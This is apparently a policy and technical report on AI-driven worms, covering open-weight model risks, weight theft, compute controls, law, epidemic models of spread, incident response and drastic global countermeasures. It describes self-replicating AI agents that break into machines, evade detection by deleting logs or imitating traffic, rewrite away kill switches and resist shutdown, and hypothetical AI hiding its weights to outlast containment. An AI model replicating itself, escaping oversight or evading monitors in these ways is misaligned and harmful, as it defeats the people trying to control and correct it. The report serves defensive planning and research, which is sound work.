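A developer's remaining option is to limit what the model can do before publishing it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October with a promise to publish the weights by 4 November. The model had become steadily better at hacking during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later stages. The company removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without the removed material on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The agent received the program's source code and a hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the agent had chosen.

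Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results alongside those of two other open-weight models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They matter even less to an attacker who can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match the uncut version's result after three. Some tasks may be beyond the released model however often it tries, so the cuts could have a larger effect than this estimate. But an attacker could also choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released Kimi.

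Someone with enough hardware could also train the missing skills back in, though this would be expensive for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. The model's size is a better protection against its use in a worm, which could hardly carry the weights. The weights of K3, on which the new model is based, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. That is about twelve times as much as the largest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments.

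Moonshot says it does not want open-weight models to extend the limits of AI hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle is useful because defenders can get the stronger models first. But it limits open-weight models only relative to closed ones, so it allows them to become more dangerous as closed models improve. Moonshot's cuts achieved little by themselves, and would achieve more if other developers made deeper ones.

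### The dispute over open weights

The case for restricting open weights is that publishing them cannot be undone. A company can correct a mistake in a hosted model the same day, but if a published model turns out to be good at running a worm, everyone who has downloaded it can keep using it for that.

Defenders still have good reasons to want open-weight models. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face asked leading American models to help analyse the attack. They refused, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. Organisations can also run open-weight models on their own hardware without sending confidential records to another company. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Researchers rely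 on these models too, and much of what is publicly known about AI worms comes from experiments with them.

The Bloomberg editorial proposes making the best closed models widely available for finding flaws and reviewing code, while restricting features that make large attacks possible, such as unsupervised internet connections and access to passwords. Defenders would then have less need for open weights. But a provider can restrict those features only on its own service, and anyone running a downloaded model can add them back.

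Commercial interests affect both sides of the debate over open-weight models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets others run the model for Moonshot.

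A ban on publishing model weights in one country would not remove models published elsewhere. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so attackers could still download Kimi or DeepSeek if the United States banned its own developers from publishing weights. A ban on using foreign models would mostly affect law-abiding defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international agreement not to publish models above a certain level of danger, with expert-level virology as their example. An agreement covering hacking ability would be harder to reach, because finding flaws to fix them takes much the same skill as finding them to attack.

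Testing open-weight models before publication and delaying the most capable ones seems more realistic than a permanent ban. During the delay, developers could give the model to software maintainers, and users could install the resulting patches. The UK institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but this estimate comes from tests of narrow skills. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, notes that the gap is somewhat longer for attacks on whole networks, so defenders may already have a little more time than the estimate implies.

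### Stolen weights

Stealing a closed model would give an attacker the same freedom as downloading an open one, and probably a stronger model. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about employees as well as outside hackers, since some staff might publish weights because they believe everyone should have them. They recommend that companies limit access to people who need it, require two-factor authentication and vet employees more thoroughly. A company could also announce, truthfully or not, that it had hidden back doors in its weights, so that thieves could not trust the stolen model.

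The three authors aim to keep out well-funded terrorists and disloyal staff, but not the most capable states. Stopping those states could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. The authors also consider public release worse than theft by a rival superpower, because the rival would have reasons to keep the model to itself. That is a sensible priority, but hackers could then take the weights from that state, as they took EternalBlue from the NSA.

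Large model weights are easier to protect because they take longer to copy over a network. A file of 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. A company can give its staff more time to notice a theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights, although this doesn't stop an employee from carrying them out on a disk.

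There is little public evidence about how well such protection works. GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model all failed. But when Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted them publicly within about a week. Vetting is much safer when approved users can send requests to a model but cannot copy it.

### Computing power

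Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that recorded each buyer, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also help prove their location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server at a known location within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in the wrong country, or one whose authorisation had expired, could disable itself.

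These controls could keep a hostile group from assembling thousands of chips to train a powerful model. They are much less useful against someone who starts with a downloaded model, needs one processor for a few hours, and could then run a worm on stolen computers. A hijacked chip in a legitimate data centre would pass every location check because it would still be where its owner had registered it.

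Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can check who their customers are and watch for suspicious use. An executive order from October 2023 required reports on foreign use of American cloud services, but the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the bill partly as a way to make cloud companies verify their customers. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

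The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that train models on American chips. Its definition of remote access covers only foreign users and uses that the government considers a serious risk, so it would not cover an American who rented a processor to start a worm. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Senate version covers customers who rent basic computing hardware but not those who train models on a managed service.

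Identity checks on all customers would do more, because a real name gives investigators a lead and may deter someone who has not thought of using a false one. Experienced criminals can avoid the checks by using a stolen account. An AI system without human help may find them harder to avoid, since the models in the RepliBench tests failed completely at getting past such checks.

### Noticing the preparations

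A release prepared at home with an open-weight model is hard to detect. But many attackers use hosted models to write malware, as most of the users in Anthropic's study of banned accounts did. An attacker might therefore use a closed model to build an agent that later runs on an open one, and the closed model's provider could detect the work before the agent spreads.

Attackers banned by one company can move to another, so companies need to share what they find. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic passes technical traces and descriptions of attackers' methods to governments and other companies. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to share information with companies too, because security agencies know about hacking methods that they seldom disclose to private firms.

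Attackers who buy stolen passwords or recruit partners also risk dealing with a police informant, but a careful hobbyist who works alone avoids that risk. This is a serious weakness, because Halstead and Righetti estimate that individual hackers are among the people most likely to want a destructive release.

### What the law covers

Deliberately releasing a harmful AI system is already a crime in the United States, the European Union and China, under laws that aren't specific to AI. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage other people's computers by sending out a program. It also covers attempts and intentional break-ins that recklessly cause damage. In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris, a graduate student, under an earlier version of the act for releasing a worm that spread across the early internet. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals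 court ruled that intending to enter the computers without permission was enough.

That reasoning would apply to an operator who told an agent to break into whatever it could find, even if the operator never chose a particular victim. Prosecutors would find it harder to convict someone who gave an agent a grandiose goal as a joke, as ChaosGPT's user may have done.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish illegal access and serious interference with computer systems and data. It also covers making or distributing programs designed primarily for those crimes, if the person intends someone to use them that way. That provision would cover an agent built to spread across other people's networks, but not a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Article 286 of China's Criminal Law covers people who create or spread destructive programs, if the consequences are serious. In 2007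 a Chinese court sentenced Li Jun, who wrote the Panda Burning Incense worm, to four years in prison.

Criminal law helps only if the authorities can find the culprit and are willing and able to prosecute. In 2000, Philippine prosecutors dropped the case against the author of the ILOVEYOU worm because the country had no law against releasing one. Most countries now have such a law, but a government may still protect hackers who attack its rivals.

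California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to the news site TensorFeed. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

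Both thresholds can miss models that are useful for a release. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. The model that copied itself from Canada to India was that size. The EU's rule is more flexible because the EU can also apply it to a model below the threshold based on that model's capabilities.

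Companies' own commitments can reach further, but they are easier to change. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This framework is voluntary, although the AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for models the Act covers, states that the voluntary framework does not depend on the legal computing thresholds.

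China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and to report them. American companies take similar steps voluntarily. Neither approach reaches someone running a downloaded model, because that person has no provider.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose making developers partly liable by default when someone uses their model to cause serious harm. A company that hosts its model could reduce its liability by improving its monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model would have to decide before publication whether the risk was acceptable, since it could do almost nothing afterwards. Liability would encourage testing and deeper cuts than Moonshot's, but courts could enforce it only against developers with money or business within their reach.

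## How fast could a released system spread, and what would stop it on a network?

Criminal law and liability come too late to slow an AI worm that is already spreading. The outbreak grows if each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other before defenders clean it or cut it off, and dies out if the average is below one. Epidemiologists describe infectious diseases the same way, and their equations can be used to estimate roughly how much each network defence helps.

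### An epidemic model for worms

The mathematics goes back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick, which *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites in its epidemic account of AI agents. Suppose a worm is able to infect *N* machines and currently has *I* of them. Each infected machine infects *b* others a day while nearly all the rest are still clean, and defenders clean a fraction *c* of the infected machines each day. Then

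d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *cI*

The left-hand side is the rate at which the number of infected machines changes. On the right, *bI* is the number of new infections a day, which the bracket reduces as the worm runs out of clean machines. The last term, *cI*, is the number of machines defenders clean each day. The equation assumes that a cleaned machine can be reinfected, as it can if its owner removes the worm but doesn't fix the weakness that let it in.

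If cleaning takes six days on average, *c* is 1/6 a day. An infected machine infects *b* others a day for 1/*c* days, so the reproduction number is *b*/*c*. While *N* is much larger than *I*, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.693/(*b* − *c*) days.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double every few days. With a doubling time of three days and no cleaning, *b* is 0.693/3, or 0.231 a day, and 10 infected machines become a million in about 50 days. Defenders can change that as follows:

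| Average time to clean a machine | *b* per day | Reproduction number | 10 machines become a million after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.231 | No limit | 50 days |
| 10 days | 0.231 | 2.31 | 88 days |
| 6 days | 0.231 | 1.39 | 179 days |
| 6 days, with a third fewer infections | 0.154 | 0.92 | Never |
| 4.3 days | 0.231 | 0.99 | Never |
| 3 days | 0.231 | 0.69 | Never |

Organisations typically need ten days just to detect an intruder, according to the Mandiant figures that Air and colleagues cite. In this example, removing the worm within ten days of infection would slow its spread but not stop it. Neither removing it within six days nor preventing a third of infections would be enough alone, but doing both would end the outbreak.

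If the reproduction number stays above one, the number of infected machines eventually levels off at *N*(1 − *c*/*b*), where defenders clean machines as fast as the worm infects them. When cleaning takes six days, that is 28 per cent of the machines the worm can infect. A small outbreak may still die out by chance before it takes off. At the same cleaning speed, the probability of this is 72 per cent (*c*/*b*) for an outbreak that starts on one machine and about 4 per cent for one that starts on ten.

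The table assumes that defenders can keep up no matter how many machines they have to clean, but a real team might manage 100 a day. With *b* at 0.231, a worm that starts on 10 machines and goes unnoticed reaches about 430 in just over 16 days. From then on it infects more than 100 new machines a day, so the team falls further behind every day.

### Slammer and the Toronto worm

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began spreading on 25 January 2003 and doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, about 30,000 times as fast as the worm in the example. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of the machines it could reach. It carried no destructive code, but it clogged networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. Code Red, a worm from 2001, infected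 more machines but took about 37 minutes to double.

Slammer spread fast because the worm was only 376 bytes and fitted into a single message, so an infected machine could send copies to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply. In the early phase, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second. At least 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so each infected machine reached a vulnerable one about every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds, which is close to the doubling time that Moore and colleagues measured.

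Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine. The operators were lucky that few essential services needed the type of connection Slammer used. Blocking a worm that spread through ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

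An AI worm spreads much more slowly than a conventional one because it has to reason about each target. The Toronto worm went from one machine to an average of 20.4 copies in seven days. Guan and colleagues report that growth was roughly linear at first, which works out at about three machines a day, and then slowed. At three machines a day, a worm would need more than 800 years to infect a million. The seven-day result also implies an average doubling time of about 1.6 days, and if a worm could keep doubling at that rate, it would go from 10 machines to a million in under four weeks.

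Neither projection is believable. The copies shared a fixed pool of processors, so more copies brought no more computing power, and a network of 33 machines soon runs out of easy targets. On a larger network, a worm that captured processors as it spread could speed up, but it would also waste time on machines it could not enter. Guan and colleagues add that an attacker who starts with a single processor may take longer than their reported times, because the first copies would have to queue for it. A doubling time of three days is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be much shorter or longer.

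Prompt worms could spread faster, since they consist only of text. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same kind of model to AI agents that exchange messages with five others in each round. If operators clean 5 per cent of the infected agents per round, the reproduction number is between 21 and 32, and at least 95 per cent of the agents end up infected. Cleaning half of them per round would divide the reproduction number by ten, but it would still be above two, so operators would also have to filter or limit the messages between agents. These figures are projections from tests on individual agents, and they probably exaggerate the spread in a real company because the model assumes that every agent talks to the same number of others.

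### Fewer targets, fewer routes and faster cleaning

Patching or retiring a machine reduces *N*, the number of machines the worm can infect. It usually reduces *b* as well, because the worm spends time trying machines it can't enter. If half of Slammer's victims had installed the patch, which had been available for about six months, each copy would have taken twice as long to find another vulnerable machine.

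Vaccination works in the same way. In the example with ten-day cleaning, where the reproduction number is 2.31, protecting 57 per cent of the machines would bring it down to one, provided that the worm spent as much time trying to get into protected machines as unprotected ones. An AI worm may do so at first, since it has to examine a machine before it can tell whether there is a way in, but it could learn to give up sooner. Actually protecting the machines is the harder condition to meet, because one patch is not enough against an AI worm.

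Guan and colleagues recommend that organisations use AI to test their own networks for weaknesses, automate the checks that slow down patching, and remove software that a machine does not need. For households, few of which will test their networks, Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, recommends installing updates and buying from makers that keep providing them. This advice does little to protect old devices that no longer get updates.

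Dividing a network reduces *b*, because each infected machine can reach fewer others. In Toronto every machine could reach the other 32, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Splitting the machines into three isolated groups of 11 would have confined the worm to the group where it started. Companies can rarely separate departments completely, because departments need some connections to each other, but many machines seldom need to reach one another. For example, a receptionist's computer seldom needs to reach the payroll server, and a camera almost never needs to.

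Stolen passwords can undo this work, because a worm that logs in as an administrator can use the connections that administrators need. The Toronto worm's password attacks usually depended on passwords it had found on other machines. Using a different password on each machine would make those passwords much less useful. The researchers also propose "zero-trust" networks, which check the identity and permissions behind every request, including those from inside the company.

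Faster detection and cleaning raise *c*. In the model, a machine matters only while it can infect others, so disconnecting it stops it from spreading the infection even if the repair takes another week. This is the strongest argument for letting a defending agent isolate machines without asking, despite the false alarms. An hour offline does little harm to the work of an ordinary office computer's user, but someone should decide in advance which machines the agent must not disconnect, such as those that monitor patients.

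Cleaning a machine fails if the weakness that let the worm in is still there. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies could reinfect a cleaned machine, and an AI worm might get in by a different route. Before reconnecting a machine, defenders need to rebuild it, change every password stored on it and find out how the worm got in. That takes far longer than disconnecting it, so a team with little time should isolate all the infected machines before repairing any.

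### Processors, model files and query traffic

An AI worm also needs resources that an ordinary worm doesn't, most importantly computing power, and this gives defenders more to look for. Suppose one infected machine in 20 has a processor that can run the AI, and the other 19 have to send their requests to it. If each such processor can plan two successful infections a day, the average infected machine causes 0.1 new infections a day, and the number of infected machines doubles about every seven days. If every machine had its own suitable processor, the number would double about every eight hours.

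Defenders can exploit this by disconnecting the machines with powerful processors first. A single disconnection could leave many infected printers and laptops with no model to direct them. But in the Toronto design, the copies switch to another processor if one disappears, so defenders would have to find nearly all the processors. That is realistic in a company that keeps a list of its graphics processors, but much harder on the open internet, where a worm might also use exposed models or stolen access keys.

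The second sign is the model file. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious, but a worm would probably carry a smaller model. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 27 gigabytes, still a lot for an office computer to receive at night. But only the machines that run the model need the file, so defenders who look only for the file would miss most of the infected machines.

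The third sign is a steady exchange of messages between those other machines and the one that runs the model. Encryption would hide the messages' contents, but defenders could still see that a security camera was contacting a graphics server all day. Arntz also mentions sustained communication between devices as a possible sign of a worm on household gadgets, though few households monitor their traffic.

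The Toronto worm left further traces. It contacted its other copies in unusual ways, added its own login keys to the machines it entered, and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn defenders not to rely on these traces, because a real attacker could tell the worm to delete records or imitate normal traffic.

A worm that copies its model slowly or uses processors only at night will attract less attention, but it will also infect fewer machines a day. This lowers both *c* and *b*. If *c* falls by a larger proportion, the attacker gains because the reproduction number rises, but the outbreak may still take longer to become large.

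Nobody has tested these defences against the Toronto worm, so we don't know how much any of them would reduce its spread. The defending agents in the cyber range contests faced an attacker that did not copy itself. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network to other researchers and to let vetted researchers apply for access to the worm. Those researchers could repeat the seven-day runs with one defence at a time to measure the effect of each.

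### Kill switches, seized servers and court orders

In several past outbreaks, defenders stopped thousands of copies at once through something all the copies shared. WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut itself down if the address answered. Marcus Hutchins registered the address while studying the worm, without knowing that this would stop it. Halstead and Righetti write that this accidental kill switch halted the attack after seven hours. It did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have done about $100 billion of damage.

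Police have also seized the servers that criminals use to control botnets. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over several hundred servers belonging to Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. Police then used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a program that removed the malware in April. By November, Emotet had returned because its operators could build a new botnet.

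Courts sometimes let police clean computers without asking the owners first. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed back doors from hundreds of American email servers under a court order. The FBI did not patch the servers or remove other malware. In January 2025 the department announced a similar operation against PlugX, spying malware, one version of which spread through USB drives. French investigators and the security firm Sekoia had gained control of the server that sent it commands, and the FBI then used PlugX's built-in self-delete command to remove it from about 4,200 American computers.

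An AI worm running on captured processors would not need such a server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it might keep working after defenders had removed the original attacker or the first machine. The older methods would then fare as follows:

| Method | What it depends on | Against an AI worm with no central server |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A stop signal that every copy obeys | Fails unless the author included one, by design or by mistake |
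| Seizing control servers | Copies that need orders from those servers | Fails |
| Sending a delete command | A channel for commands that police can take over | Fails if the copies accept no commands |
| Court-ordered removal from each machine | Legal and technical access to the machine | Could work, but slowly and only where the court has authority |
| Disconnecting infected machines | Being able to recognise them | Works |

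Even a built-in kill switch might not last, because a worm that rewrites its own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, could lose the switch.

A worm without a central server can still have a weakness that all its copies share. Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, passed its orders from one infected computer to another so that police could not stop it by seizing one server. In 2014 investigators in several countries disrupted it by feeding the infected computers false lists of other computers to contact, which directed them to machines the investigators controlled. Copies of an AI worm that shared passwords or processors would also have to trust one another's messages. Defenders might be able to exploit that trust, but they would first need to capture a copy and work out how it communicates.

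The greater difficulty is that court-ordered clean-ups are slow. Sekoia took control of the PlugX server in September 2023, about 15 months before the American clean-up ended. A worm that doubled every three days would double 30 times in three months, enough to turn one infection into a billion if there were that many machines to infect. A court order can help with the machines that remain infected after an outbreak has slowed, but only disconnecting machines, patching them and changing passwords can slow it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also predicts that these methods will keep working, because they block the worm's routes wherever its instructions come from.

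### Who does what during an incident

The usual order in computer security is to detect an incident, confirm it, contain it, remove the cause and then restore normal service. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses nearly the same order for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. For an AI worm on company networks, the work after confirmation might be divided like this:

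| Action | Who can order it |
|---|---|
| Disconnect infected machines, but leave one running in isolation for investigators | The organisation's security team |
| Disconnect the processors running the model, replace stolen passwords and close unneeded connections | The organisation, with its cloud provider for rented machines |
| Send a description of the attack to the national cyber agency and other companies | The organisation |
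| Disconnect infected customers | Internet providers and cloud companies, under their contracts |
| Clean machines whose owners do not respond | Police with a court order, where the law allows it |
| Restrict networks or data centres across a country | The national government |
| Rebuild machines, fix the weaknesses and reconnect in stages | The owners |

One infected machine should stay on because switching it off erases its working memory, which may contain the operator's original instructions. Defenders could use those instructions to learn what the worm is meant to do next, and investigators could use them as evidence against whoever released it.

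Individual organisations take the early actions, and governments have limited power to compel them. In the United States, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product, but it can only advise most private companies. In 2024, it gave agencies 48 hours to disconnect vulnerable Ivanti remote-access systems. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. An unchecked worm that doubles every three days grows by about 26 per cent in that time, so the warning would still be useful, but a worm as fast as Slammer would have finished spreading long before the warning arrived.

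There is less agreement about when an outbreak becomes a national emergency. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write procedures for escalating incidents and rehearse them regularly, and that governments protect employees who raise the alarm and consider mandatory reporting.

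These proposals suit an AI system that escapes from its developer better than one that somebody releases on purpose. Early detection depends mainly on developers' tests and monitoring, and Somani and colleagues acknowledge that open-source models are hard to monitor. If the released system runs on an open-weight model, a victim or a security company will probably notice it first. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide has a similar gap, because a worm running on stolen processors has no service provider to follow it.

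The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that could help fill the gap. Level 2 means isolated incidents outside the laboratory, level 4 means widespread incidents or measurable harm, and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work. For a worm, a threshold based on growth would be more useful, because 10 infected machines can become 10,000 in a month. If officials wait for widespread harm, it will be too late for a few companies to end the outbreak by themselves.

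Gruetzemacher argues that the response should depend on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, such as several AI systems setting one another off, automatic "circuit breakers" should cut the connections between them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. People can then investigate and restore the connections. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, so officials should impose increasingly severe restrictions and keep each one until they have checked that the threat is gone.

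A deliberately released worm belongs in the adversarial group, even if the model has no aims beyond its operator's instructions, because it will look for a way around each defence. Responders may not know for days whether the incident is an attack or an accident, but they can still use circuit breakers immediately, since a short disconnection helps in both cases. They can then treat the incident as adversarial when they decide whether to reconnect. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to leave systems disconnected if the mechanism fails or someone tampers with it. That is right for a data centre, but it could be dangerous in a hospital that cannot work offline.

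The proposal sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic the response has to be. Class 0 needs only local measures, up to shutting down one data centre, and the owners can usually handle it. Class 1 calls for restrictions on several data centres or on wider networks, which require government authority and often other countries' help. Class 2 calls for a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which needs approval from the highest political level because the shutdown itself would be a catastrophe. In the United States, the National Security Council's Principals Committee would probably advise on such decisions. RAND simulated meetings of this group of senior officials in its exercises.

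An AI worm could move from Class 0 to Class 1 just by spreading, without becoming more capable. Gruetzemacher describes a "swarm" of fairly simple agents across cloud services and household devices that together are hard to remove. Class 1 measures work poorly against such a swarm because they target infrastructure that the authorities can control, and nobody controls millions of television boxes from one place.

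Restoring service too early can restart the outbreak. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of its model on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when governments relax their restrictions. Such a system would be difficult to build, and the reassembled model might be very slow. A more likely mistake is missing an infected laptop that was switched off during the clean-up. With a doubling time of three days and no further cleaning, that laptop could lead to about 25 infected machines after two weeks and a million after two months. Reconnecting one department at a time and watching each for a couple of weeks would catch most such mistakes, but not a worm set to wait longer.

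## What could be done about one that has spread around the world?

No existing method would reliably remove a capable AI system already running on machines in most countries. Governments could try to destroy the electronics it runs on, cut the connections between its copies, or use other AI systems against it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) assesses one version of each: high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI. Vermeer chose these because the United States might be able to use them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

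The paper considers only an AI system that is about to cause a catastrophe and might keep running without people to maintain it. No AI worm built so far comes close to this. The paper leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to a data centre, although Vermeer expects them to be important in any response. Halstead and Righetti consider $100 billion of damage plausible for a worst-case WannaCry, but a worm that did that much damage would not justify the most drastic measures.

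Any attempt to eliminate the system has to destroy nearly every copy. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days. Destroying 90 per cent of them sets the system back about 10 days, and destroying 99.9 per cent sets it back about 30. Each further tenfold reduction adds only about 10 days of delay, unless defenders also make it harder for the remaining copies to spread.

### Destroying electronics with a nuclear pulse

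A nuclear weapon that explodes tens of kilometres up releases radiation that knocks electrons loose from the air. As these electrons move through the Earth's magnetic field, they create an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a one-centimetre conductor picks up about 500 volts, possibly enough to destroy a small component, and longer wires pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage power grids.

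Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do without setting one off. In July 1962 an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' lights stayed on. Modern electronics are different, and many have some protection against static electricity, which would also help against a pulse. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and Vermeer expects large computing facilities to provide similar shielding.

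Each explosion would also cover less ground than people often assume. Vermeer estimates that the pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. At the same rate, covering all the world's land would take 1,500. That would use most of the warheads the United States had deployed in 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists estimated at roughly 1,770. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

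Other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding over their territory and could reasonably take it for a first strike. Even without a war, people would lose the electricity that runs their hospitals and water pumps, along with the computers they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. An AI with backups on shielded machines might recover before people did.

Vermeer doubts that an electromagnetic pulse is viable, and the case against it is even stronger than that. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power there instead. Otherwise, the pulse would have to cover so much land that it could do more harm than the AI.

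### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would leave the copies intact but separate them. They could no longer reach victims on distant networks, and those on machines without a suitable processor would lose contact with any model running outside their local network. An agent like the one Symantec found, which relied on other people's exposed models, would stop working. But copies with a model on their local network could continue to spread there.

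The internet has no central switch because it consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. A few very large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, connect the other networks. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Vermeer thinks most of these providers are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to do it. Many networks also have monitoring systems that would probably detect the change and start to reverse it.

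The system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses is more centralised. It relies on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers shut down, other servers would keep working from stored copies for a while, but Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day. However, software can use numerical addresses directly. Slammer spread by trying them at random, so the shutdown would not have affected it. This kind of shutdown would therefore disrupt people more than it would disrupt a capable AI system.

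The physical connections are harder still to cut. Networks connect to one another at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. A satellite connection of 10 megabits per second could carry a 27-gigabyte model in about six hours. Blowing up foreign exchange points or cutting another country's cables could also start the kind of conflict that a nuclear pulse would risk.

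Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders. In January 2011 Egypt made its internet providers withdraw nearly all their routes. Most of the country went offline within an hour and stayed offline for five days. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for most of that time, and some Egyptians got online through dial-up connections to foreign providers. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, not counting losses to businesses that used the internet. In November 2019 Iran took about a day to cut most of its foreign connections, but its domestic network kept running, so a worm already inside the country could have continued to spread.

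These cases show that a government can quickly disconnect companies that have to obey it. They provide little evidence about a worldwide shutdown, which would need the cooperation of many governments and of companies that might lose billions.

A shutdown would also have to last much longer than Egypt's. Suppose the shutdown stopped every new infection, and defenders needed ten days on average to clean a machine. After five days, 61 per cent of the infected machines would still be infected. Reducing a million infected machines to one would take about 138 days.

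The work would probably go more slowly than that, because the people doing it also need the internet to send patches and compare findings. Facebook had this problem on a small scale in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command led it to withdraw its own internet routes. Its engineers' usual tools relied on the same network, so some of them had to go to the data centres in person, and the outage lasted about six hours.

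### AI that competes and AI that hunts

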